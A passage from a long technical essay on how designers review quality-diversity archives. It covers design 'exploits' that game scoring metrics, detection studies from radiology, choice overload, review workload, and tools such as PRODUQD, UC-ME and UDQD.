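| 4 | ABS plastic | 1.00 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 5 | Aluminium | 2.60 | 1.5 | 102 | 8 |

Goldstein and colleagues sorted the students' reasons into rationalistic (weighing pros and cons), intuitive and emotive. All 19 explanations were rationalistic, and one was also emotive. The assignment probably encouraged this by asking for at least 200 words, too many for a brief reason such as "it looks better". A rationalistic explanation can still rely on a wrong figure, because the category describes only the form of the reasoning.

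Nine of the 19 ranked the safety factor as the most important property, and the most popular bracket had the highest one, 102. This means the material would give way only under about a hundred times the load. In a bracket that is supposed to be light, such a high number suggests that either the bracket contains far more material than it needs or somebody entered the wrong load. Goldstein and colleagues print only one student's explanation for this choice. The student noticed that 102 was far above the rest and counted it as an advantage. The choice may still be sensible, because the task was to choose a starting point and a designer can remove material later.

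Some students read an extreme value as a strength. The team did not deliberately include any false figures, so the study does not show whether students would have noticed one.

### Experience and intuition

Professionals might do better than students, but most of the evidence on them comes from interviews. Bradner and colleagues interviewed 18 people for Autodesk, and Saadi interviewed six experienced designers who use commercial generative tools. Saadi's designers described rerunning a tool with altered inputs until they were satisfied with both the performance and the styling. *Observations on the implications of generative design tools on design process* reports notable differences between how expert and novice computational designers use such tools, so results from students may not apply directly to experts.

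Walton and colleagues call for a study with professional engineers. Their earlier survey found that practising engineers often distrust automated design algorithms. This distrust could help engineers catch exploits, but it could also make them reject sound designs more often.

In *EvoRobogami* (Huang, Howard and colleagues, 2022), 13 students with some experience of robot design built legged robots for flat ground, bumpy ground and a valley whose asymmetry most designers find hard to think about. The team included these robots among the starting designs for MAP-Elites and compared the results with searches started only from random designs. The students' robots could improve or harm the final result, depending on their quality. They were most useful when the problem was intuitive, which suggests that designers' intuition is likely to fail on problems like the valley.

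These students supplied the initial designs rather than judging a finished archive. If intuition works the same way in both roles, reviewers will be least reliable when good designs behave in unexpected ways, which may also be when exploits are hardest to tell apart from sound designs.

### Rare targets and wrong advice in other work

None of these experiments measured a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for exploits in an archive. Research on baggage screening and medical images has used planted targets and recorded the misses, but it is only indirect evidence about designers.

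In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People decide more quickly that nothing is there when they rarely find anything.

Trained professionals show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12%.

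Designers might miss exploits in a similar way when an archive contains few of them. Detection should be harder for designers than for radiologists, who know what a tumour looks like, because a designer may not know what form an exploit will take. But radiologists have to judge every image, while a designer can ignore most of an archive, and an exploit that nobody picks does little harm.

Exploits are also more common among the designs people look at than in the archive as a whole, because they have high scores. Suppose 12 of 600 designs, or 2%, are exploits. If six of them are among the 20 highest-scoring designs, a designer who looks at those 20 first sees exploits 30% of the time. The higher rate may lead the designer to miss fewer exploits, but only if some are obvious enough to put the designer on guard.

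A designer can also go back and look again. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people still miss some kinds of rare target even then, so a chance to reconsider may reduce these misses without eliminating them.

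Designers see a computed score next to each design, so experiments on how people respond to wrong advice are also relevant. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the experimenters had made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did so for 82% and 46%.

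Experience helped, but wrong advice still misled expert radiologists more than half the time. Radiologists could judge the image for themselves, but a designer cannot see drag in a picture of a vehicle shell, so a wrong score might mislead designers even more. However, a designer can simulate the shell again, which exposes a surrogate error more clearly than a second look resolves a doubtful mammogram.

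### An experiment with planted exploits

An experiment on archives could borrow the hospital study's method. The experimenters would simulate every shell in an archive of vehicle shells with a more accurate solver and have independent engineers check each one for practical faults. They would keep only the sound shells and add three known kinds of exploit: ordinary shells whose predicted drag is too low, shells with accurate drag but no room for the rider, and shells that score well because of a fault in the usual simulator that the more accurate solver does not share. Gaps left by the encoding would need a separate test with whole maps.

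The archives would vary in size and in their share of exploits, for example like this:

| Designs in the archive | Exploits at 2% | Exploits at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 200 | 4 | 20 |
| 800 | 16 | 80 |

Experiments with the smallest archives need the most reviewers. If 20 engineers each review one archive with a single exploit, there are only 20 chances to detect an exploit. With a true detection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Giving each engineer five different small archives would reduce it to about 10 points at best, because one person's judgements are not fully independent.

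The reviewers should be practising engineers, with a group of students for comparison. They would first choose three shells to develop further, with no mention of exploits, because a warning would lead them to look for errors instead of choosing designs. A second group would receive the warning, to show how much it helps. Everyone could use the simulator, and the software would record which shells they open and which they simulate again. These records would distinguish exploits that a reviewer examined and accepted from those the reviewer never opened.

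The share of exploits among the chosen shells should be compared with a baseline. Picking at random from an archive with 10% exploits would select an exploit 10% of the time, while always picking the highest scorer could select one every time if exploits score highest. Human judgement adds protection if reviewers choose exploits less often than a simple rule that picks equally good shells, such as simulating the 20 highest scorers again and taking the best.

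After choosing, the reviewers would mark every shell in a sample as sound or suspect. The sample has to include odd-looking shells that are sound, or a reviewer could succeed by rejecting everything unusual. Both error rates are necessary, because a high detection rate may only mean that the reviewer is strict. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

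where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose one engineer detects 80% of the exploits and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound shells, while another detects 60% and wrongly rejects 8%. Their d′ values are 1.68 and 1.66, so they are almost equally good at telling exploits from sound shells, and the first is simply quicker to reject. A team that can easily replace a rejected shell may prefer the strict engineer, and a team looking for unusual ideas may prefer the other.

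The experimenters should reveal the exploits only after reviewers have finished the last archive. A reviewer who learns early that a shell was false will examine the rest more suspiciously, and designers at work seldom get such feedback before they build something.

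## How the work of review grows with the archive

An archive with k divisions on each of m features has kᵐ cells, so each added feature multiplies the number of designs it can hold by k. The airfoil map had two features with 25 divisions each. Suppose somebody adds a third and a fourth feature, fills every cell and spends 30 seconds reviewing each design, which is a short time for a building layout with four objectives.

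| Features | Cells | Time to look at every design once | Comparisons needed to match every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 5.2 hours | 195,000 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 130 hours | 122 million |
| 4 | 390,625 | 3,255 hours | 76 billion |

Reviewing an archive with two features takes most of a working day, with three features more than three weeks, and with four about a year and a half. Real archives are somewhat smaller because some cells stay empty.

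A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons than matching every pair. Each comparison eliminates one design, so choosing one winner from 625 designs takes 624 comparisons. But the winner has to survive nine or ten rounds, and if the designer picks the better design in 95% of comparisons, with independent mistakes, the best design survives ten rounds only about 60% of the time. When designs exploit flaws in the scoring, the mistakes are probably not independent, since a false score that impresses the designer in one round will impress them in the next.

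### Finding, checking and trusting

A designer may go through an archive to find a design worth developing, to check a design they have already picked, or to decide whether to trust a pattern across the whole map, such as the effect of an airfoil's height on its drag.

A larger archive takes longer to search only if the designer insists on finding the best design. Suppose one design in 50 would satisfy them. If they view designs at random, they will find a satisfactory one after about 50 on average, which takes 25 minutes at 30 seconds each, whether the archive holds 625 designs or 390,625.

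Checking a picked design need not take longer as the archive grows. Simulating one vehicle shell again takes about a minute and a half, however many other shells the archive holds. The number of checks depends on the share s of shortlisted designs that fail. On average, the designer has to check 1/(1 − s) designs to find one that passes, which is 1.05 designs when 5% fail and ten when 90% fail.

Trusting the pattern is different, because the pattern depends on every cell. A designer who only wants to know how common errors are can check a random sample. If all 100 designs in a sample pass, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the archive would fail, for an archive of almost any size. That 3% is 19 designs in the smallest archive above and nearly 12,000 in the largest.

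A sample is much less informative about where the errors are. In the airfoil map, the worst drag predictions clustered in one region. If ten neighbouring cells out of 625 are wrong, a random sample of 100 misses all ten about 17% of the time. To check each region, the designer could divide each feature into five bands and simulate 20 designs in every combination of bands. This takes 500 simulations for two features, 2,500 for three and 12,500 for four. At a minute and a half per shell, 12,500 simulations would take 13 days. A designer willing to assume that each feature affects the error separately and in a simple way would need far fewer simulations.

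### Exploits among the accepted designs

Suppose that a share q of the designs under review are exploits, and that the reviewer has a detection rate h and a false-alarm rate f. The share of exploits among the designs the reviewer accepts is then

q(1 − h) / [q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

The top line counts the exploits that get past the reviewer, and the bottom line counts everything the reviewer accepts.

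As an invented example, suppose that 5% of designs are exploits (q), and that the reviewer catches 80% of exploits (h) and wrongly rejects 10% of sound designs (f). Of 1,000 designs, 50 are exploits, and the reviewer accepts 10 of them. The other 950 are sound, and the reviewer accepts 855. Exploits therefore make up 10 of the 865 accepted designs, or about 1.2%. The reviewer also rejects 95 sound designs, more than twice the 40 exploits caught.

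The formula does not include the archive's size, but size can change its inputs. If a long session tires the reviewer and the detection rate drops from 80% to 50%, the share of exploits among accepted designs rises from 1.2% to 2.8%. A change in q, the share of exploits among the designs under review, can have a larger effect. If q is 50% and the reviewer still detects 80% of exploits, 18% of the accepted designs are exploits.

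### Why a shortlist sorted by score collects exploits

Reviewing only the highest-scoring designs saves work, but it raises the share of exploits among the designs reviewed. Suppose the scores of sound designs follow a normal curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and exploits follow the same curve with 20 undeserved points added. In an archive of 1,000 designs with 5% exploits, about 21 designs score above 75. About 6 of these come from the 950 sound designs and 15 from the 50 exploits, so exploits make up more than 70% of the shortlist.

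A reviewer with the same rates as before would accept about three of those exploits and five of the sound designs. More than a third of the accepted designs would then be exploits, compared with 1.2% of those accepted from the whole archive.

A larger archive makes this worse. In an archive of 10,000 designs, of which 5% are still exploits, the top 20 all score above about 87. Hardly any sound design reaches that score, so about 19 of the 20 are exploits. The reviewer spends no more time than before, but over 80% of the accepted designs are now exploits. These figures depend on the invented 20-point bonus. A smaller bonus would weaken the effect, and if exploits scored no higher than sound designs, sorting would not push them towards the top.

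In the second part of his essay on generative design, Bentley writes that the best design according to the metric is "quite often" a cheat that exploits a loophole in the representation, the algorithm or the metric, though he gives no count. He adds that designs with terrible scores sometimes contain a stroke of genius, and a list sorted by score would put those at the bottom.

Sorting also undoes the variety that the archive was built to provide. In the velomobile maps, the 20 shells with the least drag would probably come almost entirely from the cells with the smallest volumes, where a rider may not fit. A designer can avoid this problem by first picking a suitable volume and then sorting only the shells in that part of the map, but this still favours shells whose drag the surrogate has underestimated.

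### How soon people tire

The best-documented limits on this kind of reviewing come from interactive evolution, which is evolutionary search with a person's judgement in place of the computed score. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on it, covering uses from computer art to fitting hearing aids. He reports that fatigue usually limits a search to 10 or 20 generations. Screen space limits the number of images in each generation, and a person's memory limits the number of sounds or films.

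SBART, an art program in the survey, displays 20 images per generation. Within Takagi's limit of 10 to 20 generations, the user sees 200 to 400 images, fewer than the 625 designs in a full 25 by 25 map. The comparison is loose, because the limit summarises normal use and is not an experimental result. Also, a user of interactive evolution has to review every generation because the search has no other guide, while a designer with a finished archive can skip whole regions.

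Takagi also points out that a person searching by taste needs to reach only an area of the design space, not an exact optimum, because designs that look the same to them are equally good. That supports the estimate that finding a satisfactory design need not take longer in a large archive. He also notes that people's ratings of the same image or sound drift over time. In simulations that used drift measured in real people, this did little harm because evolutionary search tolerates noise, but a designer who makes one final choice has no later generations to correct a poor judgment.

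The survey also includes a comparison of lighting designs for a computer-generated scene. In that comparison, interactive evolution helped people with little or no experience but was not significantly useful to experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and reached it faster by adjusting the lights themselves.

### Whether more options lead to worse choices

In psychology, choice overload is the idea that a larger set of options makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) offered grocery shoppers a tasting table with either six or 24 exotic jams. Of the shoppers who saw six, 30% went on to buy a jam, compared with only 3% of those who saw 24.

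Later experiments often did not reproduce the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, the larger set reduced satisfaction, willingness to choose or the amount consumed by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12. This average is practically zero, but the results varied a good deal, with some experiments showing strong overload and others a clear benefit from more options.

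Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman disputed the analysis in the same issue of the journal, and Scheibehenne and colleagues answered them in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*. In 2015 the critics published their own meta-analysis and concluded that overload does occur under identifiable conditions, such as when the options are complex, the task is hard or people are unsure what they want. The two sides disagree less about the data than about whether an average across such different situations is informative, and for archives the conditions matter more than that average.

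Some results in the 2010 collection suggest what those conditions might be. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and positive values mean overload.

| Options | Smaller and larger set | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | 1 attribute | −0.12 |
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | 6 attributes | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | 4 attributes | −0.28 |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | 9 attributes | 0.54 |
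| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | Time pressure | 1.21 |
| Wallpapers | 60 and 300 | Hypothetical choice | 0.54 |

Overload appeared when each option had many attributes, and each layout in the Autodesk housing archive has seven measured values (four objectives and three features). It also appeared under time pressure, though with only 21 participants in each chocolate condition. Across all the experiments, the larger sets averaged 34 options, and only the wallpaper experiment used a set close to the size of an archive. Its 65 participants were less satisfied with a choice from 300 wallpapers than with one from 60.

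Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people who knew the domain or had clear preferences beforehand benefited from more options. An engineer who needs a shell of a certain volume should therefore cope with a large archive better than a student with no such requirement. But people browse archives partly because they don't yet know what they want, in which case this advantage may disappear.

None of these measures shows whether people chose well, since a designer may be satisfied with an exploit, or may reject one despite finding the archive frustrating.

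### Davis and Bentley against large sets of options

Daniel Davis (2020), who writes about architecture and technology, argued that generative design was doomed as a way of designing buildings. He used the term for a process in which the designer states the goals, an algorithm produces many options, and the designer picks one. Software companies presented the number of options as an advantage. Davis considered it a symptom of bad software that cannot separate good ideas from poor ones and so produces hundreds on the chance that one will work. He compared this to buying more lottery tickets and said that no architect would present a hundred schemes to their boss.

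He also argued that choosing is harder work than it looks. Professors, he suggested, might rather write one article than grade 100 student essays, and comparing 100 buildings properly would take much longer than reading 100 emails. The choice is even harder when the options are similar. Hiding the weak options requires a measure of quality, and in architecture the measures that are easy to compute are seldom the important ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers scored buildings by the walking time between rooms because they could calculate it. So the designer must either filter by a doubtful measure or look through everything.

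The lottery-ticket argument applies poorly to an archive of elites and better to a method that returns many designs nobody would want. In the T-DominO benchmark, for example, three-quarters of the designs in NSGA-II's set were lopsided. The argument about measures applies fully to archives, because the computed score filters the designs before the designer sees any.

In a 2023 epilogue, Davis withdrew his prediction that generative design was doomed, but the tools that had succeeded by then offered few options. Midjourney, an image generator, returned four pictures for each request, and ChatGPT returned one answer. Davis thought Autodesk had put most of its effort into the wrong problem, generating and sorting hundreds of options. He also conceded to a reader from mechanical engineering that the process could work where the constraints are known and performance is easy to define, which is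 truer of the airfoils than of the housing.

Bentley, who works in the field, reaches a similar conclusion. When the artist Gordana Novakovic was planning an artwork about the immune system, he offered her an evolutionary program that would let her breed the shapes of the cells. She asked whether she would have to look at hundreds or thousands of options, then said she would make the cells out of clay. A colleague scanned the clay models for the finished work. "Excessive choice does not give control," Bentley writes. He recommends giving designers a few viable options, or a few adjustable parameters that produce a valid design at every setting.

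### How much the order of a map helps

Defenders of quality-diversity can reply that an archive is ordered, unlike the unsorted pile Davis and Bentley have in mind. Moving along the volume axis of a shell map is similar to changing one of Bentley's adjustable parameters, except that some designs along the way may not be valid.

If a designer likes designs more the closer they are to one favourite cell, they can find that cell without viewing the whole archive. On a 25 by 25 map, they can start in the middle, look at the four neighbours, move to the best and repeat. The favourite is at most 24 steps away, and each step reveals at most three new designs, so they see fewer than 80 of the 625. With a third feature, also divided into 25 intervals, the same method takes at most 36 steps and shows them fewer than 190 of 15,625 designs. The archive becomes 25 times larger, but the maximum number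 of designs they see only slightly more than doubles.

Searching the archive by moving to preferred neighbours works only if neighbouring designs are similar in the ways the designer cares about. The two encodings showed that shells with the same volume and curvature can look different. If the designer's preferences change sharply between neighbouring cells, the designer gets stuck at the first design they prefer to its neighbours. An exploit with a very good score is a likely place to get stuck.

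Evidence that order helps people choose is indirect. Kahn and Wansink offered people jelly beans in six or 24 varieties. According to figures that Scheibehenne and colleagues collected, people ate more from the larger assortment when it was organised, in all three studies, and size made no significant difference when it was disorganised. Eating more sweets is weak evidence that order would help someone choose a better building. The galleries in the car game are more relevant, but the random gallery and the MAP-Elites galleries held different cars, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order.

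In a comment under Davis's essay, Marcelo Bernal describes a similar experience from showing designers sets of 2,000 variations. Bernal writes that they feel overwhelmed at first but "just love it" once they see data analysis, such as which inputs affect the results most. With that analysis, designers trust the pattern across the whole set instead of looking at thousands of variations. If the scores are systematically wrong, the pattern will be false, and designers will find it just as appealing.

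### Archives with many features or no grid

One way to use many features without an enormous grid is to fix the number of cells in advance, spread that many centre points over the range of the features, and assign each design to the nearest point. The archive then no longer grows as features are added, but its cells get wider. If there were 10,000 cells and all were cubes, each would cover 1% of each feature's range with two features, but 40% with ten. A reviewer has no more designs to examine, but learns less from a design's position in the archive. More candidates with quite different features also compete for each cell, and a single exploit can displace all of them.

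Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, remove the grid altogether. Their algorithm, SQUAD, improves a fixed number of designs together and maximises

Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²),

where fᵢ is the score of design i, bᵢ lists its features, the second sum runs over all pairs, and γ (gamma) sets how far apart designs should be. Two designs that both score 80 and have identical features count for 80 in total, as if there were only one. At a distance of γ they count for about 131, and far apart for the full 160. The formula therefore rewards high scores and pushes similar designs apart.

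Before a SQUAD search begins, the designer can set how many designs there will be to review. Reviewing 200 designs at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes, whether they vary in two features or in sixteen, the most that Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested. But SQUAD has no fixed layout of cells, so the designer cannot open the cell for a given volume and curvature, or see from an empty cell that a combination may be impossible. SQUAD also needs scores and features that change smoothly enough for the computer to calculate slopes, which many flow simulators do not provide.

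Exploits can still enter the set because the formula uses computed scores. The push between two designs also grows with their scores, so an exploit with a falsely high score would push sound designs with similar features further away. A reviewer who rejected the exploit would then find fewer alternatives nearby. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments did not look for exploits.

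*Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cells and improves the search. When there are many features, most new designs land in cells the search has already filled, and ordinary methods stall. Discount Model Search trains a neural network to estimate how well the search has already covered any combination of features, and favours designs that exceed the estimate. On a mathematical test problem with ten features, it filled 89% of 10,000 cells, while MAP-Elites filled 2%. If a designer spent 30 seconds on each design, reviewing the archive would take about 74 hours instead of about two.

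The same method lets the user supply example pictures instead of defining features. Tjanaka and colleagues gave it 10,000 landscape photographs and asked for a picture of a hiker's face to suit each one. It filled only 3.77% of the cells, but that still leaves 377 faces, which would take more than three hours to review. MAP-Elites filled more cells, but many of its pictures were far outside what the image generator was trained to produce, so they received heavy penalties. A count of filled cells can make an archive look richer than it is.

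Pictures of landscapes and faces are easier to read than rows of ten numbers. One published example matches a snowy landscape with a baby in warm clothes, which Tjanaka and colleagues present as a sign of variety. The score came from a model that rates how well a picture fits the words "a photo of the face of a hiker", and anyone who looks at the picture can question whether a baby fits that description.

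## Showing fewer designs and letting choices steer the search

Software can shorten the review by showing the designer a few designs instead of the whole archive. It can also feed the designer's choice back into the search, so the next archive contains more designs like it. PRODUQD does both for aerodynamic shapes, and UC-ME does both for floor plans. UDQD, a successor to PRODUQD, also changes the score. All three give the designer fewer chances to see an exploit and make choosing one by mistake more damaging.

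### How PRODUQD picks ten airfoils to show

PRODUQD (Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity) begins with a SAIL run. In their 2018 experiment, Hagg and colleagues used SAIL to fill a 25 by 25 map with airfoils described by ten parameters. PRODUQD then looks for groups of similar airfoils. This is difficult with many parameters, because a design's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away. PRODUQD therefore first applies t-SNE, a method that arranges the designs in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close.

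For each design i, t-SNE calculates the probability that it would pick design j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where x stands for a design's parameters, σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of i reaches, and the sum runs over all the other designs. On the picture, the probability is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²) instead. t-SNE moves the points around until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible.

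Suppose a design has only two possible neighbors, at distances 1 and 2, and σ is 1. The nearer one has an 82% probability of being picked, and the farther one 18%. If the nearer one is at distance 1 on the picture, the farther one has to be at about 2.8 to keep the same probabilities. The picture therefore exaggerates the gaps between groups. This makes groups easier to find, but distances on the picture no longer measure how much two airfoils differ.

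A second method, DBSCAN, finds the groups. A design with at least four others within a set distance is in the core of a cluster. A design near a core design but with fewer neighbours is on the cluster's border. DBSCAN labels any other design as noise, which means it belongs to no cluster.

PRODUQD shows the designer one prototype per cluster, the member with the smallest total distance to the others (the medoid). For example, if five airfoils lie along a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, the prototype is the one at 3, because its distances to the others add up to 7 and every other airfoil's total is at least 8. Hagg and colleagues don't use the average, 3.2 in this case, because an averaged shape might perform badly or be impossible.

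The designer picks one or more prototypes, and SAIL restarts from all the members of the chosen clusters. This produces a new archive with new clusters and prototypes, and the designer can choose again.

Over 30 SAIL runs on the airfoils, this procedure found ten clusters on average, or one prototype for about every 60 cells. Clustering the ten parameters directly gave only four. Hagg and colleagues also used an index, where 0 is perfect, of how often two designs in the same cluster were farther apart than two in different clusters. t-SNE scored 0.05 and the direct method 0.36. They seem to have measured these distances on the flat picture, in which case the index shows only that the groups are distinct there. In his thesis, Hagg marks some clusters in one set as problematic because a single prototype represents a wide variety of shapes.

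To test the steering, the team repeated the process for each of the five largest clusters, with 500 simulations per run. After the first round, the software always took the prototype nearest to the first choice. The resulting airfoils resembled the chosen prototype more than those from an ordinary SAIL run and scored about as well. Some still fell into clusters that the software had not chosen.

### The car mirrors that drifted back

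The second case was a car's side mirror, described by 51 parameters and scored on drag at 11 metres per second. The map had 16 by 16 cells, with the mirror's length and the curvature of its edge as features. After 300 simulations, the software, rather than an engineer, chose the two prototypes that differed most and continued the search separately from each, up to 600 simulations. Each round produced 18.8 prototypes on average, or one for about every 14 cells.

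The chosen prototype influenced the general shape of the later mirrors, but these mirrors drifted away from it. Hagg points out one mirror that looks more like the rejected prototype than the chosen one. He says the evidence that restarting can steer the search is inconclusive, although the same chapter's summary describes it as positive.

PRODUQD changes only where the search starts. Rejecting a design does not lower its score, so the search can return to a rejected design that scores well, even if it is an exploit.

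### Exploits behind a prototype

Clusters help the reviewer when many exploits share a shape. The mirror's score did not include how much of the road the driver can see. If the search produced mirrors too small to be useful, they would probably look alike and form a cluster, and an engineer could reject them all after looking at one. The published results do not report such a cluster, and the drifting mirrors suggest the rejection might not last beyond the next round.

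Exploits scattered among sound designs are harder to find when the designer sees only one prototype per cluster. Suppose 5% of 625 airfoils are exploits, spread at random over ten equal clusters. The chance that none of the ten prototypes is an exploit is about 60%. But each cluster has around 62 members, including about three exploits. If the designer picks a cluster after seeing only its sound prototype, those exploits also become starting points for the next search.

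An exploit that resembles nothing else in the archive is not shown to the designer. The published algorithm creates one prototype per cluster, and neither the 2018 paper nor the thesis describes a way to show the designs that DBSCAN labels as noise. These designs don't become starting points either, because they belong to no cluster. This hides isolated exploits from the designer for one round, but it also hides isolated designs that are sound. The robot that walked on its elbows might well have been classed as noise. Neither source reports how many designs were left out.

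Hagg and colleagues mention that the highest-scoring member could represent each cluster instead of the most central one. An exploit with an inflated score would then often be the design shown, so the designer could catch it. But a designer who rejected it might also reject 61 sound airfoils. Showing both the central member and the top scorer would double the number of designs shown to about 20. If the two had similar shapes but very different scores, the designer would have a reason to simulate the top scorer again.

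If a designer chooses an exploit whose false score comes from a surrogate error, SAIL will probably correct the error, because many of the next simulations will be of similar designs. If the simulator is wrong or the score omits a goal, the new simulations will still produce high scores, and the search will fill more cells with variants of the exploit. After two or three rounds, every prototype on the screen might share the flaw, leaving the designer no sound design to compare them with. This follows from how PRODUQD restarts the search, but its tests did not track any exploits.

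### Four floor plans at a time

UC-ME (User Controlled MAP-Elites) shows even fewer designs. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* tests it on floor plans for a Mediterranean apartment with ten spaces, including verandas and a balcony. The archive has 64 by 64 cells, and its two features are how compact the rooms are and how close the corners are to right angles. The score measures how closely each room's area matches the area requested. A valid plan must also meet constraints such as connected rooms, correctly placed doors and windows, and passages at least half a metre wide.

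The software first fills about 1% of the archive and places a window of 9 by 9 cells over the middle of the plans it has found. It shows the designer four plans from this window. The designer picks one, and the window moves to centre on it. The software selects 10,000 parents from inside the window, mutates them and stores any improvements, including those that land outside the window. It then shows four more plans.

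The team compared six rules for picking the four plans.

| Rule | Plans shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any four in the window |
| Quadrants | One from each of four triangles, cut along the diagonals |
| Squares | One from each quarter, cut along the middle lines |
| Edges | One from each edge, or the nearest to it |
| Corners | One from each corner, or the nearest to it |
| Medoids | The central plan of each of four clusters |

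Unlike PRODUQD's clusters, those in the last rule depend on a plan's position in the window, so two plans in the same cluster have similar compactness and angles but may have quite different layouts.

The team tested the rules with 12 artificial users instead of architects. Each user picked the plan with the highest value on a formula made from the two features. Eight kept the same formula throughout, and four switched to another after five choices. Each rule was compared with the five others for every user, which made 60 comparisons per rule. The corners rule showed significantly more varied plans in 58 of its comparisons. The medoids rule showed significantly higher-scoring plans in 31, more than any other rule.

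The team then compared these two rules with plain MAP-Elites after ten choices, which it considered a realistic number for a person to make before tiring. With the corners rule, the average plan in the archive suited the user significantly better than under MAP-Elites for all 12 users, and the best plan did so for nine. With the medoids rule, the counts were ten and four. MAP-Elites filled more of the archive in every case. For one user that reversed its preference after the fifth choice, the results had almost caught up with those of MAP-Elites by the tenth choice and were better by the 25th.

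These artificial users chose by compactness and angles, the same features along which the window moves. An architect might care about the view from the living room, which neither feature measures, and the paper acknowledges that the method works best when taste is related to the features. The artificial users also could not notice faults in a plan. For example, a hall half a metre wide and ten metres long would have the five square metres the brief asks for and would not break the rule on passages. Most people would reject a plan with such a hall at a glance, but an artificial user would pick it if it had the best value on that user's formula.

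A human user of UC-ME also could not reject all four plans, because the software expects one choice per round. If all four had impractical halls, the designer would have to stop or pick the least bad one, and the search would then continue around that plan. The three plans not chosen stay in the archive with their scores unchanged. With the corners rule and a full window, choosing one corner moves the window far enough to exclude the other three plans, so they temporarily stop being parents. With medoids, a plan the designer disliked can remain in the window and keep producing offspring.

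Over ten rounds, the designer sees at most 40 plans, less than 1% of the cells in a full archive. An exploit the designer never sees can still be a parent of some of those 40 plans.

### Turning a selection into a score

UDQD (User Driven Quality Diversity) deals with the drift that affected the car mirrors. Hagg and colleagues introduced it in 2019. The designer divides the archive into selected and rejected designs, and the software lowers the score of any new design that lies closer to the rejected ones. It calculates the drift

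d = a / (a + b),

where a is the distance to the nearest selected design and b the distance to the nearest rejected one. Drift is 0 for a selected design and 1 for a rejected design. The new score is

f × (1 − wd),

where f is the old score and w sets the strength of the penalty. For a design with a = 1 and b = 3, drift is 1/4. With w = 0.5, the software multiplies the score by 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, so a score of 60 becomes 52.5.

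The software measures these distances on a t-SNE plot. t-SNE can't add new designs to an existing plot, and it may produce a different plot each time it runs. UDQD therefore trains two Gaussian processes on the existing plot, one for each coordinate, to predict where a new design would lie. It keeps these models fixed after the designer has chosen, so the choice means the same thing throughout the search.

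The test domain was a maze with three rings around the starting point and three exits in each ring. The score rewarded short routes to a path's end point, wherever that was, and a 30 by 30 archive stored paths by their end points. A fixed rule simulated a user who wanted paths that left the inner ring by one particular exit, a preference the score did not include. The rule selected every path that took that exit.

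In the path-planning task, each design was a list of seven points that the path had to connect. In the robot task, each design was a neural network with 92 adjustable weights that steered a robot through the maze. A slight change to a path usually doesn't change which exit it goes through, but a slight change to the network can make the robot turn further at the start and leave by a different exit.

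The table shows median results for a run without steering, a restart from the selected designs as in PRODUQD, the changed score alone, and the restart and changed score together. The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because they are separate medians and some paths never leave the inner ring.

| Method | Path: right exit, % | Path: wrong exit, % | Path: drift | Robot: right exit, % | Robot: wrong exit, % | Robot: drift |
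|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33 | 66 | – | 33 | 66 | – |
| Restart only | 65 | 18 | 0.17 | 44 | 52 | 0.48 |
| Changed score only | 58 | 39 | 0.01 | 60 | 39 | 0.03 |
| Both | 72 | 7 | 0.00 | 60 | 36 | 0.02 |

The combination worked well for the paths. For the robot, restarting added little, and more than a third of the designs still used the wrong exit even though the user never made a mistake.

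Low drift did not always mean that the search had followed the user's wishes. In the path task, changing the score alone gave far lower drift than restarting alone (0.01 against 0.17), but more than twice as many paths took the wrong exit. The user cared about exits, and drift is only a stand-in for that preference because it measures distance on a picture of the designs' parameters. Clear space around lawns was a similar stand-in for carbon storage in the housing map.

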